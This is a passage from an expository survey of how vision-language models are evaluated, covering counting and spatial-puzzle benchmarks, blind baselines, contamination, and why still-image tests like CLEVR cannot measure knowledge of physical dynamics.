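| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9 | 84.8 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 35.1 | 55.0 |
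| People | 90.3 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

(The table leaves out OpenAI's o3, which the researchers used for a separate experiment with tools.)

The 17 other models, which range from small open ones to GPT-5.2, did little better than chance on the abstract puzzles. Their average greatly understates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The three frontier models also differ too much for their averages to describe each one well. On abstract 3D puzzles they averaged 34.6 percent, but Claude Opus 5 scored below the average of the 17 weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at rotating abstract figures but by far the worst of the three at rotating realistic ones.

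Small differences in the table are unreliable, since each model answered each puzzle only once. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0 percent on abstract 3D puzzles, five points more than at high effort. The abstract and realistic sets contain different puzzles of the same kind, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of realism alone.

Access to tools can affect a model's score more than its age does. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, without and then with tools for running code and for cropping, enlarging and rotating the picture. Its accuracy rose from 48.6 to 96.4 percent on realistic 3D puzzles, and from 55.8 to 82.7 percent on all realistic puzzles, higher than any of the frontier models scored without tools. Even with tools, it scored only 35.2 percent on abstract 3D puzzles. Anyone quoting a score should therefore say whether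 the model had tools, as Anthropic does for Chartography.

In 2026, other researchers tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on objects built from 10 to 15 colored cubes and drawn from two opposite sides. When asked how many cubes there were of each color, 28 of 30 people gave a completely correct answer, while the best model did so 7.2 percent of the time. The 3D drawing caused much of the difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 3.0 percent on the drawings and 52.4 percent when the same cubes appeared as separate flat tiles.

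The researchers also ran three of the models without the images. All three answered "3" to every question about how many floors of an object were visible, and scored 43 percent. In a multiple-choice version of another counting task, the researchers deliberately made the third option correct every time. Without any images, Gemma 4 31B always chose that option and scored 100 percent.

### Counting and remembering

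Small models make mistakes even when counting plain shapes. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, generated pictures of one to ten objects on which people make no errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted black dots correctly 76.1 percent of the time and colored polygons 53.7 percent. Its dot counts were within one of the right number 96.2 percent of the time. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.2 percent on dots but 88.8 percent on realistic objects. Che and colleagues attribute the higher score on realistic objects to the training data, which presumably contain more photographs of objects than pictures of dots. They tested no frontier model.

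A correct count may also come from memory. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) contains 554 pairs of generated pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. It tested 14 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In about three quarters of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the normal number. People scored 98.9 percent on the normal pictures and 97.5 percent on the altered ones, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which removes individual slips.

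Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on altered ones, below the 64.6 percent of the open model Gemma 4 31B. A test with only normal pictures would have ranked Sonnet above Gemma, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know which model counts what is in the picture. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

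Blind baselines can miss this shortcut. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were recognizing the parrot in the picture and recalling its usual number of legs. Counting tests need some pictures in which the usual number is wrong. These should include missing parts as well as extra ones, because models gave the usual number far more often when a part was missing.

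### Separating perception from reasoning

Wang and colleagues put each of their paired counting questions to a model in three ways. In the first, the model had to report the two counts from the picture. In the second, it received the correct counts without the picture and had to compare, add or subtract them. The third was the ordinary question, with the picture and no help. The results are percentages:

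| | Both counts correct | Correct when given the counts | Ordinary question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 94.5 | 37.5 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9 | 99.0 | 32.4 |

Molmo answered the ordinary question correctly more often than it counted both groups correctly. This is possible because a model that counts 6 and 3 instead of 7 and 3 can still correctly identify the larger group.

For 46.1 percent of the ordinary questions that Qwen got wrong, it had succeeded at both steps separately. Molmo's share was 17.7 percent, because it miscounted so often. A wrong answer may therefore reflect a failure to combine seeing and reasoning rather than a failure at either one. The ordinary questions asked for the answer at once, so part of the problem may be that the models had no room to write out intermediate steps. On similar questions about charts, all four models in the study did better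 when they wrote down the values before answering from them in a second step. Wang and colleagues tested only small open models, so their figures should not be applied to frontier models.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took a different approach, scoring descriptions and answers separately on 209 realistic VRIQ puzzles. Each model described a puzzle and then solved it, and GPT-5.2 judged the description against one that people had checked. When its description was right, Claude Opus 5 answered 91.1 percent of puzzles correctly. The published figures imply that it also correctly answered 27 of the 30 puzzles it described wrongly, or 90 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern. GPT-4o solved 90.7 percent after a right description but only 2 of 16 after a wrong one. Errors in the description therefore hardly affected the two frontier models' answers. Perhaps these models had left out details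 that they did not need, or that they used without mentioning.

Giving models a correct description along with the picture raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on sequence puzzles from 38.3 to 66.7 percent, but it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 5.9 points on any kind of puzzle. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not test this on the frontier models.

Replacing images with captions tests whether the questions need visual information that is hard to put into words. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* gave Qwen3-VL-32B another model's captions instead of the images. Its scores on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and the mathematics test MathVista fell by less than 6.35 percent, while its score on VisReason fell by 48 percent. (These must be relative drops, since no model reached 48 percent on VisReason even with the images.) Part of the VisReason drop comes from the type of answer, because some questions require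 drawing a box, and a caption helps little with that.

### Working through a score

The following example is invented. A test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, and a model scores 78 percent.

Wrong labels limit the score a model can reach, so the first step is to estimate that limit. Suppose reviewers check 200 questions chosen at random and find 10 wrong answers in the key, or 5 percent. A model that was always right would score about 95 percent, though with so small a sample the limit could be anywhere from 92 to 98. The reviewers should not check only the questions that models miss, because faults are concentrated there. After Yuan and colleagues removed easy questions and those that could be answered from the text alone, human reviewers confirmed faults in 1,569 of the remaining 8,831, almost 18 percent. A large share of a strong model's few remaining errors may therefore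 be faults in the test.

Next comes the part that can be guessed. Without the photographs, the best available model scores 40 percent. The photographs could add at most 55 points to that, and the tested model gained 38:

(78 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 0.69

The model achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement, which is a fairer summary of its use of the images than 78 percent.

Supplying a correct description of each photograph that does not give away the answer raises the score to 88 percent. Of the 17 points between the original score and the ceiling, 10 are probably due to perception, and the other 7 come from reasoning or from failures to combine the steps. This division is approximate because, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out, a model may also reason better about text than about pictures.

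The last check is for contamination, the presence of test questions or images in the training data. Suppose 400 of the questions were online before the model's training ended and 600 are new. The model scores 84 percent on the old questions and 74 percent on the new ones. If people find both groups equally hard, 74 percent is the better estimate of its ability. If the ceiling and the blind score are also the same for both groups, the model's share of the possible improvement falls to (74 − 40)/55, or 62 percent.

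With real tests, it is often impossible to know what a model trained on. VisReason's questions come from websites and a collection of Chinese civil service exams, and some of VRIQ's abstract puzzles are altered public exam questions. Memorized exam questions probably did not raise VRIQ's abstract scores much, though, because most models did better on its realistic questions, which are new.

Searching for copies of test questions will not detect training on new questions of the same form, which can also raise scores. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 158,226 such questions, with only the final answers to learn from, and its score on their test rose from 37.5 to 93.7 percent. Training of this kind had also raised scores on VSI-Bench.

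## What a still-image test can and cannot show about a changing world

A perfect score on CLEVR does not show whether a system knows what happens when somebody pushes a cube, even if its designers have ruled out guessing, memorized answers and every other shortcut they can think of.

### Two worlds with the same pictures

The program behind a CLEVR question computes the answer from the scene's state, s, alone. It never uses the dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), which determine how an action a changes that state.

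Imagine two worlds that contain exactly the same CLEVR scenes. In one, rubber things slide when someone pushes them and metal things stay put. In the other, metal things slide and rubber things stay put. For the red metal cube and the blue rubber sphere on the table, the answers to four questions would be:

| Question | World where rubber slides | World where metal slides |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the thing left of the sphere? | red | red |
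| Is the cube the same material as the sphere? | no | no |
| If someone pushes the cube, will it move? | no | yes |
| If someone pushes the sphere, will it move? | yes | no |

CLEVR contains only questions like the first two, so its answers are the same in both worlds. A system can get the same score whether it has learned one rule, the other, or neither.

A high CLEVR score does not show that a system knows how the world changes. NS-VQA scored 99.8 percent with functions that never move anything. But a high scorer may still have this knowledge. People also do well on CLEVR, and they know what happens when they push things.

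In CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues made the information in each image "complete and exclusive" so that common sense could not help anyone answer. They therefore deliberately excluded knowledge of how things move, which is part of common sense. Their software also placed the objects at random, so the positions reveal hardly anything about physics. Photographs reveal more, because a world with different dynamics would produce different photographs. Cups, for example, stand on tables and not in midair because unsupported cups fall. A system could learn some of this from photographs and use it to infer a half-hidden table under a cup. GQA uses photographs, but its answers, like CLEVR's, come from scene graphs alone, so its questions do not require a system to predict the effect of an action.

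### Three meanings of "static"

People may call a test static because its input is a single unchanging image, because its questions are about the present state of the scene, or because the test-taker cannot act. CLEVR is static in all three ways, so it is easy to treat the three as one fault. The two-worlds argument depends only on what the questions are about.

Replacing the image with a video does not necessarily help. In *GRASP* (2023), Jassim, Holubar and colleagues used ten-second videos from a game engine, but one of their tests shows a ball on a table and asks about its color, which a single frame would be enough to answer.

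Letting the system act makes more of a difference. In their review of datasets, Suglia and colleagues noted that the agent can change its environment in IQA, a test of interactive question answering, but not in VQA v2 or GQA. To find out whether there is milk in a refrigerator, an agent must know that pulling the handle opens the door, even though the question is about the present state.

A question about a still image can also concern change. One of Antol and colleagues' examples for the VQA dataset is "Is this person expecting company?" Two wine glasses on a table might suggest that the answer is yes. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) lists a nearly identical question among those that may need "quite advanced reasoning". The question concerns an event that has not happened yet, but it names no action and, strictly speaking, asks what the person expects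 now.

Some recent tests use still images to measure more than recognition. *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) criticizes many visual reasoning tasks for emphasizing "static recognition". In its own tests, a model sees one image of a maze, a box-pushing puzzle or a real scene before some event, and must answer a question about the outcome. *DominoBench* (2026) also uses still images to test physical reasoning over several steps.

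A question that mentions actions does not always test knowledge of their effects. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives models a first picture from a robot's viewpoint in a simulated home, a list of actions in the right order, and the later pictures in random order, which the models must put in order. GPT-5 got about 85 percent of the steps right with two pictures to order and 47 percent with nine, while people stayed near 95 percent. Guessing also works less well with nine pictures, but that cannot explain the gap between GPT-5 and people. *ENACT* defines an action as a change in the scene graph, such as a refrigerator becoming open, so the list already gives each action's result. The model mainly has to recognize these results and keep track of them. In the two imaginary worlds, a model given a list that included "the cube moves to the right" would not need to know whether metal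 slides.

### Predicting a push from a photograph

Mottaghi, Bagherinezhad and colleagues (2015) trained a network to predict how an object in a still photograph will move, in *Newtonian Image Understanding*, published the year the VQA dataset appeared. They chose 12 simple kinds of motion from school mechanics, such as falling, swinging and sliding down a slope, and used a game engine to make 66 short videos of them from different viewpoints. The network finds the video frame that best matches the photograph. That frame identifies the kind of motion and the moment within it, such as a ball at the top of its arc. The game engine then supplies the direction of the force and the rest of the path.

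That system predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. A year later, in *"What happens if..." Learning to Predict the Effect of Forces in Images*, Mottaghi, Rastegari and colleagues (2016) introduced a system that predicts the effect of a push. They called most existing methods passive because those methods could locate a sofa but could not predict how it would move if someone pushed it from behind. Their system receives a photograph, the location of an object in it, and the point, direction and strength of a push. It predicts the object's movement in up to six steps, choosing one of 17 directions or "stop" at each step.

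The photographs do not show what a push would have done, so the researchers used a physics simulator to get the correct answers. They rebuilt the rooms from 10,335 photographs with 3D annotations, pushed objects in the simulator at random, and recorded the results. The best version of their network predicted the whole sequence correctly for 19.8 percent of the 34,777 test pushes, compared with 8.5 percent for copying the result of the most similar training example.

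The network had evidently learned something about pushes, but it is hard to tell how much it learned from the photographs. Mottaghi and colleagues put chance at about 0.1 percent because the test contains about 1,000 different sequences. This baseline is too low if some sequences, such as an object not moving at all, are much more common than others. They did not include a better comparison, such as a network that received the push but not the photograph.

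Their other results also look better than they are. One version's score rose from 16.5 to 59.8 percent when predictions within one edit of the correct sequence were accepted. Under that rule, predicting that a stationary object moves one step counts as correct. To test performance on unfamiliar objects, they removed one category at a time from the training data, and average accuracy fell by less than half a point. But they measured accuracy on the whole test set, where even complete failure on one of 50 categories might lower the score only slightly.

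The simulator also gave all objects the same weight and treated each one as a box, so the network learned dynamics that differ from those of a real room. Better simulation would solve only part of this problem, because a photograph seldom shows whether a suitcase is full or empty. Question writers can state the weight, show a short demonstration first, or ask only questions that have the same answer for every plausible weight.

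### The argument from experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, made the best-known case that systems need to act. They describe five increasingly broad sources from which a system can learn language: a collection of texts, the text of the whole internet, perception, action in an environment, and social life. To illustrate the limits of perception, they ask, "Would a ceramic or paper plate make a better frisbee?" They expected a system that had seen endless hours of video to fail, because it had never thrown different objects and could not try out a guess.

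They thought video would give a system much that people take for granted and so leave out of text, and would help with questions like "Will this car fit through that tunnel?" Suglia and colleagues' review takes up their argument. Researchers have acted on the same concern by designing embodied question answering, in which an agent moves through a simulated building to find the answer.

This argument is about learning, while the two-worlds argument is about testing, and either could be right without the other. A system might learn from video what happens when people push things and then take a test with no questions about it. The frisbee question is now a poor test because it has been online since 2020, and a model's training data may include a discussion of it.

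More recently, researchers have described the missing ability as a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the next state from the present one. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) divides this ability into perception, which establishes the current state, and prediction, which works out how it will change. This makes it possible to check whether models that succeed at one also succeed at the other.

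### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association questions concern what one observation suggests about another. In an example from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions concern what will happen if someone changes something from outside. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen.

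Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an invented medical example in which the levels come apart:

| Level | Notation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | How many patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
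| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | Of the patients who died without the drug, how many would have survived with it? | about 2% |

The drug looks helpful when patients who took it are simply compared with those who didn't, but giving it to everyone would lead to more deaths. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps these people and harms the rest.

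Their mathematical model consists of rules, each of which sets one variable from other variables and hidden factors. One rule determines who takes the drug. To calculate the effect of an intervention, they replace that rule with a fixed value, so that everyone takes the drug whatever their symptoms, and leave the other rules unchanged. The notation do(x) stands for this replacement.

They then prove that data from one level almost never settle the questions of a higher level. A second medical example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient:

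| Kind of patient | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover with the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

An observer finds that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The observer would find the same if the treatment did nothing. In this example, however, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters, because the patients of kind B would recover too. If the treatment did nothing, the rate would stay at one half. No number of further observations of the same sort would distinguish the two cases.

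Bareinboim and colleagues call the general result the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, which means that for every model there is another that looks the same to an observer but responds differently to some intervention.

The two-worlds argument has the same form, since the two worlds agree on every question of one kind and disagree on questions of another. But it doesn't need the theorem, because CLEVR contains no observations of pushes from which to infer their effects. The theorem matters more for videos, the obvious improvement on still images. If furniture movers push only furniture with wheels and lift the rest, someone who watches them will find that furniture rolls whenever people push it. That association is true, but relying on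 it would lead the viewer to predict wrongly that a bookcase without wheels would roll if pushed.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general proof that causes can't be inferred from observations. With additional assumptions, such as which variables can influence which, researchers can often calculate the effect of an intervention from observations. If they know the mechanism, as in Newtonian physics, they can simulate any intervention.

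### Defenses of still-image tests

Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR to find weaknesses in reasoning about what a picture shows, and it revealed several. They did not present it as a test of knowledge about a changing world, so the two-worlds argument is an objection only to reading more into the score. This defense works less well for the VQA dataset, because Antol and colleagues offered their task as a candidate for an "AI-complete" problem, one that would require solving artificial intelligence in general. Whether the argument applies depends on what people claim on the basis of a score. A developer can cite a high GQA score as evidence that a system recognizes and compares objects in photographs, but not as evidence that it is ready to handle dishes.

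Another defense is that perception comes first and is best tested alone. A system that confuses a cube with a sphere cannot reliably predict what will happen when they collide, and if its prediction is wrong, nobody can tell which ability failed. Jassim and colleagues gave GRASP two levels for this reason. The first tests whether a model can identify shapes, colors, positions and directions of movement, and the second tests whether it can judge if a video is physically plausible. On the second level, 2023 models scored no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, while people scored 80 percent. The models had also been unreliable on the first level, so their failure on the second is weak evidence about their knowledge of physics.

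If perception is necessary for prediction, a low score on a still-image test suggests that a model will also predict poorly. A high score suggests that it will predict well only if perception was the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues tested whether it was by selecting cases of objects colliding, sliding and falling in which the models had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. For four models from 2024, accuracy in predicting the next state was at most 4 points higher in these cases than overall, and for collisions three of the four did slightly worse. Perception errors therefore explained little of the models' difficulty with prediction, unless the perception questions missed something that mattered, such as an exact distance.

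The stronger models in the same study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, scored between 92 and 100 percent on comparing the sizes of objects, and people scored 93 percent. On predicting where a simulated car would end up, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored between 81 and 85 percent, compared with 98 percent for people. Scores for predicting collisions and sliding were 60 to 79 percent. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so a score near 80 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, and these models are well over a year old. Even so, the results show that a model can match people at one task about the present state and trail them at prediction.

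A still-image test might also predict an ability it does not measure, provided that ability tends to occur together with the ones it does measure. Some evidence supports this. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, Qwen2-VL had the highest average on both perception and prediction, and the later models improved on both. Five models were tested on both ENACT and VisReason (the set of still-image puzzles from *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*). GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were the top two on each, but GPT-5 nano was third on VisReason and last on ENACT's longer sequences.

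Five models are too few to establish a correlation, and even a strong one could arise because larger and newer models do better at almost everything. If so, it would no longer hold once a developer trained a model specifically for still-image questions. NS-VQA is the extreme case of such a model. Jassim and colleagues note that on CLEVRER, a test with videos of colliding objects, the systems of the time also did well at description and poorly at explanation and prediction. To show that a still-image score is a good indicator, researchers would need to compare many models of similar size and age, and check whether training that raises one score also raises the other.

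A model can predict the result of one physical action well and another poorly. In one simulator, Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3 percent of the time but did little better than chance at predicting the result of pushing one. In another simulator, its accuracy on dropping was only 59.2 percent. Since success at predicting drops did not carry over to pushes, or even to drops in a different simulator, success at naming colors is unlikely to be a reliable sign that a model can predict either action's result.

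The strongest reply is to the argument from experience. The web is full of recorded interventions, including videos of people pushing, dropping and breaking things, instructions, repair manuals, and reports of controlled experiments. A system that learns from them has access to more than associations, even if it has never acted itself. This is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies only that answering a question about interventions takes knowledge at the level of interventions or above. Someone else may have supplied that knowledge. Qwen2-VL's score of 95.3 percent on dropping supports this reply, since its developers trained it mainly on recorded images, videos and text. Bisk and colleagues were probably too pessimistic about actions that people often film or describe.

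Records of other people's actions have a weakness, though, because those people chose what to do for reasons that may be connected with the outcome, as with the doctors who gave the drug to resistant patients and the movers who pushed only what had wheels. A model may also learn accidental associations. Gao and colleagues found that models tended to rate blue objects as faster than green ones, although color has no effect on speed.

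The best test of this reply would use worlds that the records do not cover. A designer could build the two imaginary worlds in a simulator, show a model a few pushes from one of them, and then ask about a new object in a still picture. The designer would then show pushes from the other world and ask the same question about the same picture, for which the correct answer would now be the opposite. A model that can work out the dynamics from the pushes would change its answer, while one that relies on what it remembers about rubber and metal would give the same answer both times. Models made a similar mistake when they miscounted the ears in altered pictures of rabbits because they relied on remembering how many ears a rabbit has.

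## Asking what an action would do

A question test can cover dynamics using still images if it describes an action and asks about the scene as it would be afterwards. *CLEVR_HYP* (Sampat, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) does this with CLEVR-style pictures. In one item, the action is painting a small green ball cyan, and the system must compare the number of cyan spheres with the number of yellow cubes in part of the scene without seeing the repainted ball.

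### Answers from an edited scene graph

An action can add an object, remove objects, change an object's color, size, shape or material, or move an object, either across the table or on top of another one. Software writes the sentences from templates and rewords them, and each sentence has its own functional program. For "Paint the sphere green", the program would be

`change_attr(color, filter_shape(sphere, scene()), green)`

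The software finds the sphere in the scene graph and changes its color. It then runs the question's program on the edited graph to get the answer, as in CLEVR.

Suppose the scene is the row with the red cube, the blue sphere and the green cylinder. The action is "Move the cube to the right of the cylinder", and the question is "How many things are left of the sphere?"

| Step | Operation | Result |
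|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the cube | red cube |
| 2 | Move it and update the relations | new order: sphere, cylinder, cube |
| 3 | Find the sphere in the edited graph | blue sphere |
| 4 | Find everything left of it | nothing |
| 5 | Count | 0 |

Before the move, the answer was 1. Sampat and colleagues required the action to change the answer, so a system that ignores the action gets the question wrong.

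This rule creates its own shortcut. If the action always changes the answer, a system could answer a yes/no question for the original picture and reverse the answer, whatever the action was. Three of the five question types have yes/no answers, and all five types are equally common in the ordinary test set. The shortcut matters much less in a balanced version of the test, where "yes" and "no" are only two of 27 about equally common answers. Including some questions whose answers stay the same would remove the shortcut.

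Sampat and colleagues tested four systems. One read a written description of the scene. Another was LXMERT, which received the picture, action and question together. The remaining two first edited either the picture or the scene graph and then answered the question. The figures are percentages:

| System | One action | One action, balanced answers | Two actions | Question with "and", "or" or "not" |
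|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 57.2 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 55.2 |
| LXMERT | 63.9 | 65.2 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| Edited picture | 64.7 | 69.5 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Edited scene graph | 70.5 | 68.6 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| People | 98.4 | not tested | 96.2 | 96.6 |

The chance score of 3.7 percent, which assumes every answer is equally likely, is too low a baseline for the ordinary test. Always answering "yes" would score about 30 percent on that test if "yes" and "no" are equally common. A system that received the action and question without the picture would have been a better comparison, but Sampat and colleagues did not include one.

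A two-action item may involve putting a purple object on a small red cube and then turning the purple object cyan. LXMERT lost almost 15 points on such items, the system that edits the scene graph lost 6, and people lost 2.

The scene-graph system wrote the correct program for 91.2 percent of attribute changes and 88.6 percent of removals, but for only 65.9 percent of additions and 66 to 69 percent of moves. People had written the functions that carry out the edits, so these figures measure how well the system translated sentences into programs. The lower scores are not evidence that the effects of adding and moving things are harder to understand. A sentence about adding an object has to describe the new object and its place, which gives the system more to get wrong.

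### Learning effects from pairs of scene graphs

A follow-up replaced the hand-written edits with learned ones. Sampat, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Action-Effect Dynamics for Hypothetical Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, started from pairs of scene graphs, one from before an action (S) and one from after it (S′). An encoder E compresses the difference between the two into a list of 125 numbers, and a decoder D has to rebuild the second graph from the first graph and this list:

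S′ = D(S, E(S, S′))

If the only difference is that a green cube has turned red, the list has to carry that change. At test time there is no second graph to encode, so the researchers then keep the decoder fixed and train a language network L to produce a suitable list from the action's sentence:

S′ = D(S, L(sentence))

The complete system turns the picture into a scene graph, applies the learned edit, and passes the new graph to NS-VQA's question-answering part.

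The system scored 76.4 percent with one action and 69.2 percent with two. Training on pairs, which let it observe what changed before learning the words for it, raised the one-action score by about 31 points, from 45.7 percent. *Learning Action-Effect Dynamics from Pairs of Scene-graphs* (2022), a shorter account of the same system, reports that performance leveled off at about 20,000 pairs.

The size of the improvement over earlier systems is less certain. The follow-up compares its 76.4 percent with the earlier 70.5 percent, but its test set has 13,500 questions, which matches the size of the balanced test, not the ordinary one. If it used the balanced test, the earlier score to compare against is 69.5 percent, and the gain is 6.9 points rather than 5.9.

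In its learned edits, the system often treated painting a blue sphere red as removing the blue sphere and adding a red one in the same place. This gives the right scene graph, and CLEVR_HYP has no questions whose answers depend on whether the sphere was painted or replaced.

### When the sentence gives away the effect

The main objection to CLEVR_HYP is that its sentences already state the effects of the actions they describe. Someone who hears "Paint the sphere green" can conclude that the sphere will be green without knowing anything about paint. The remaining work is only to find the right entry in the scene graph, change it, and answer from the new version.

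Sampat and colleagues wrote that their work was not about intuitive physics. They assumed that any object can rest on any other, so a large cube can sit on a small sphere. Actions in the dataset also never fail.

A designer can check whether a question tests dynamics by writing its answer for each of the two imaginary worlds, one where rubber slides and one where metal does. After "Move the cube to the right of the cylinder", no object is to the left of the sphere in either world, so asking what is there does not test dynamics. If the question is whether the cube is still in line with the other objects after "Push the cube away from the camera", the answer depends on which material slides.

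Questions that pass this check usually describe what the agent does and leave the result open. "Drop the cup" leaves open whether the cup breaks, which "Break the cup" would give away. A question about removing an object can also pass if it asks where something resting on that object ends up. An older test, TIWIQ (2018), used pushing, rotating, removing and dropping on a simulated tabletop. According to Sampat and colleagues, it had only 1,020 items with hand-made answers, and systems had to reply in free text, which is harder to score than answers chosen from a fixed list, as in CLEVR_HYP.

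Bookkeeping can still be hard when there is a lot of it. ENACT, the test in which Wang and colleagues had models put pictures from a simulated home in order, also gives each action as a change in the scene graph. It has 8,972 questions from 29 household activities, and half of them reverse the task. The model receives the pictures in the right order and has to put the actions in order. The table gives the percentage of steps that were right:

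| | Order 2 pictures | Order 9 pictures | Order 2 actions | Order 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 37.0 | 87.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7 | 20.2 | 73.3 | 28.5 |
| People | 93.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

Wang and colleagues take models' better scores on ordering actions than on ordering pictures as a sign that models are better at explaining past changes in words than at simulating future ones visually. A simpler explanation may be that ordering actions takes fewer comparisons. When the pictures are already in order, a model can compare each one with the next and look for a sentence that fits the difference. When the pictures are shuffled, it has many more pairs to compare, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to prediction alone.

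The models' mistakes also depended on which hand the robot used. When ordering pictures, GPT-5 mini mistook a left-hand change for a right-hand one in 9.4 percent of cases and made the opposite mistake in 4.7 percent. Its accuracy fell with a fisheye or very wide camera view, but hardly changed when the researchers recolored the robot. InternVL3.5, the only model they tested on 960 questions made from real videos, did about as well on those as in the simulator, so simulated pictures probably do not explain the low scores.

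### Choosing the picture that follows

A test is harder to pass by editing a list when the answer must be a picture. In *ACT-Thor*, Hanna, Pedeni and colleagues (2022) showed a system what a robot sees in a simulated room, gave it an action such as "throw", and asked it to choose the resulting view from four pictures. Two of the wrong pictures show the same object after other actions. The third wrong picture shows the result of the right action on the same kind of object in a different room, so a system that looks only for a broken plate may choose that one.

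The test has 4,451 questions with 12 actions and 20 kinds of object. Some of its verbs, such as "break" and "fill", imply the result, but the system still has to know what a broken plate looks like. Hanna and colleagues left out sets in which two actions, such as pushing and pulling, have outcomes that are hard to tell apart. Seven students still averaged only 81.4 percent on a sample of 210 questions, so some of the remaining questions are probably ambiguous.

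One of their best systems learned a separate table of numbers, or matrix, for each action. If **b** is the list of image features for the first picture and M is the matrix for "throw", the system predicts the features of the next picture as

**a** = M**b**

and chooses the candidate whose features match **a** best. With image features from a network trained in the same simulator, this system did about as well as people in rooms it had not seen. On laptops, cups and books, which were missing from its training data, it scored about 70 percent. With features from CLIP, which had not trained in the simulator, its score on these objects was below 60.

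Accuracy on the new objects ranged from 41 percent for "open" to 99 percent for "drop". Hanna and colleagues suspect that "drop" was easy because the robot's view changes after it drops something. If so, the system could pick the correct picture by its camera angle without knowing where a dropped cup lands. Designers who use a simulator should check for side effects like this, since a blind baseline will not reveal them.

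WM-ABench, which Gao and colleagues built to separate perception from prediction, generates its wrong answer choices more systematically. It simulates either a different action from the same starting scene or the same action from a different starting scene. Each wrong picture therefore shows something that could happen in the simulator, so a model cannot rule it out for looking impossible. The benchmark covers 23 narrow abilities with over 100,000 questions from six simulated environments.

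Qwen2-VL had the highest average scores in the main comparison, 67.7 percent on perception and 47.5 percent on prediction. The models did especially badly when they had to combine effects. In one task, two balls hit a third at the same time. If one comes from the lower left and the other from the lower right at the same speed, their sideways pushes cancel and the third ball moves straight up. The best model scored 40.2 percent on this task, compared with 84.0 percent for people. After a series of moves through a simulated home, the best model chose the correct view 43.8 percent of the time, while people did so 90.0 percent of the time.

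These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models that Gao and colleagues added, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made little progress on the tasks that combine actions.

A model may also base a prediction on something irrelevant, as when models rated blue objects as faster than green ones. To measure how much a property such as color affects a task, Gao and colleagues change only that property and compare the accuracies:

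s-RE = (1/N) · Σᵢ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

Here pᵢ is the accuracy with the *i*-th of N colors and p̄ is the average. If a model counts blue objects correctly 80 percent of the time, green ones 70 percent and red ones 60 percent, the score is (10/70 + 0 + 10/70)/3, or about 9.5 percent. The score for color's effect on counting ranged from 5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy would vary a little by chance even if color had no effect, so a score near 5 percent is weak evidence of an effect. The score also doesn't show the direction of an error. To find out whether a model favors blue objects, a designer has to compare its answers when the blue object is faster with its answers when the blue object is slower.

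### Checking the prediction behind the answer

A model can still answer a multiple-choice prediction question correctly by guessing. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked models to write out the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer. A program then checked whether these parts agreed with each other and with the scene.

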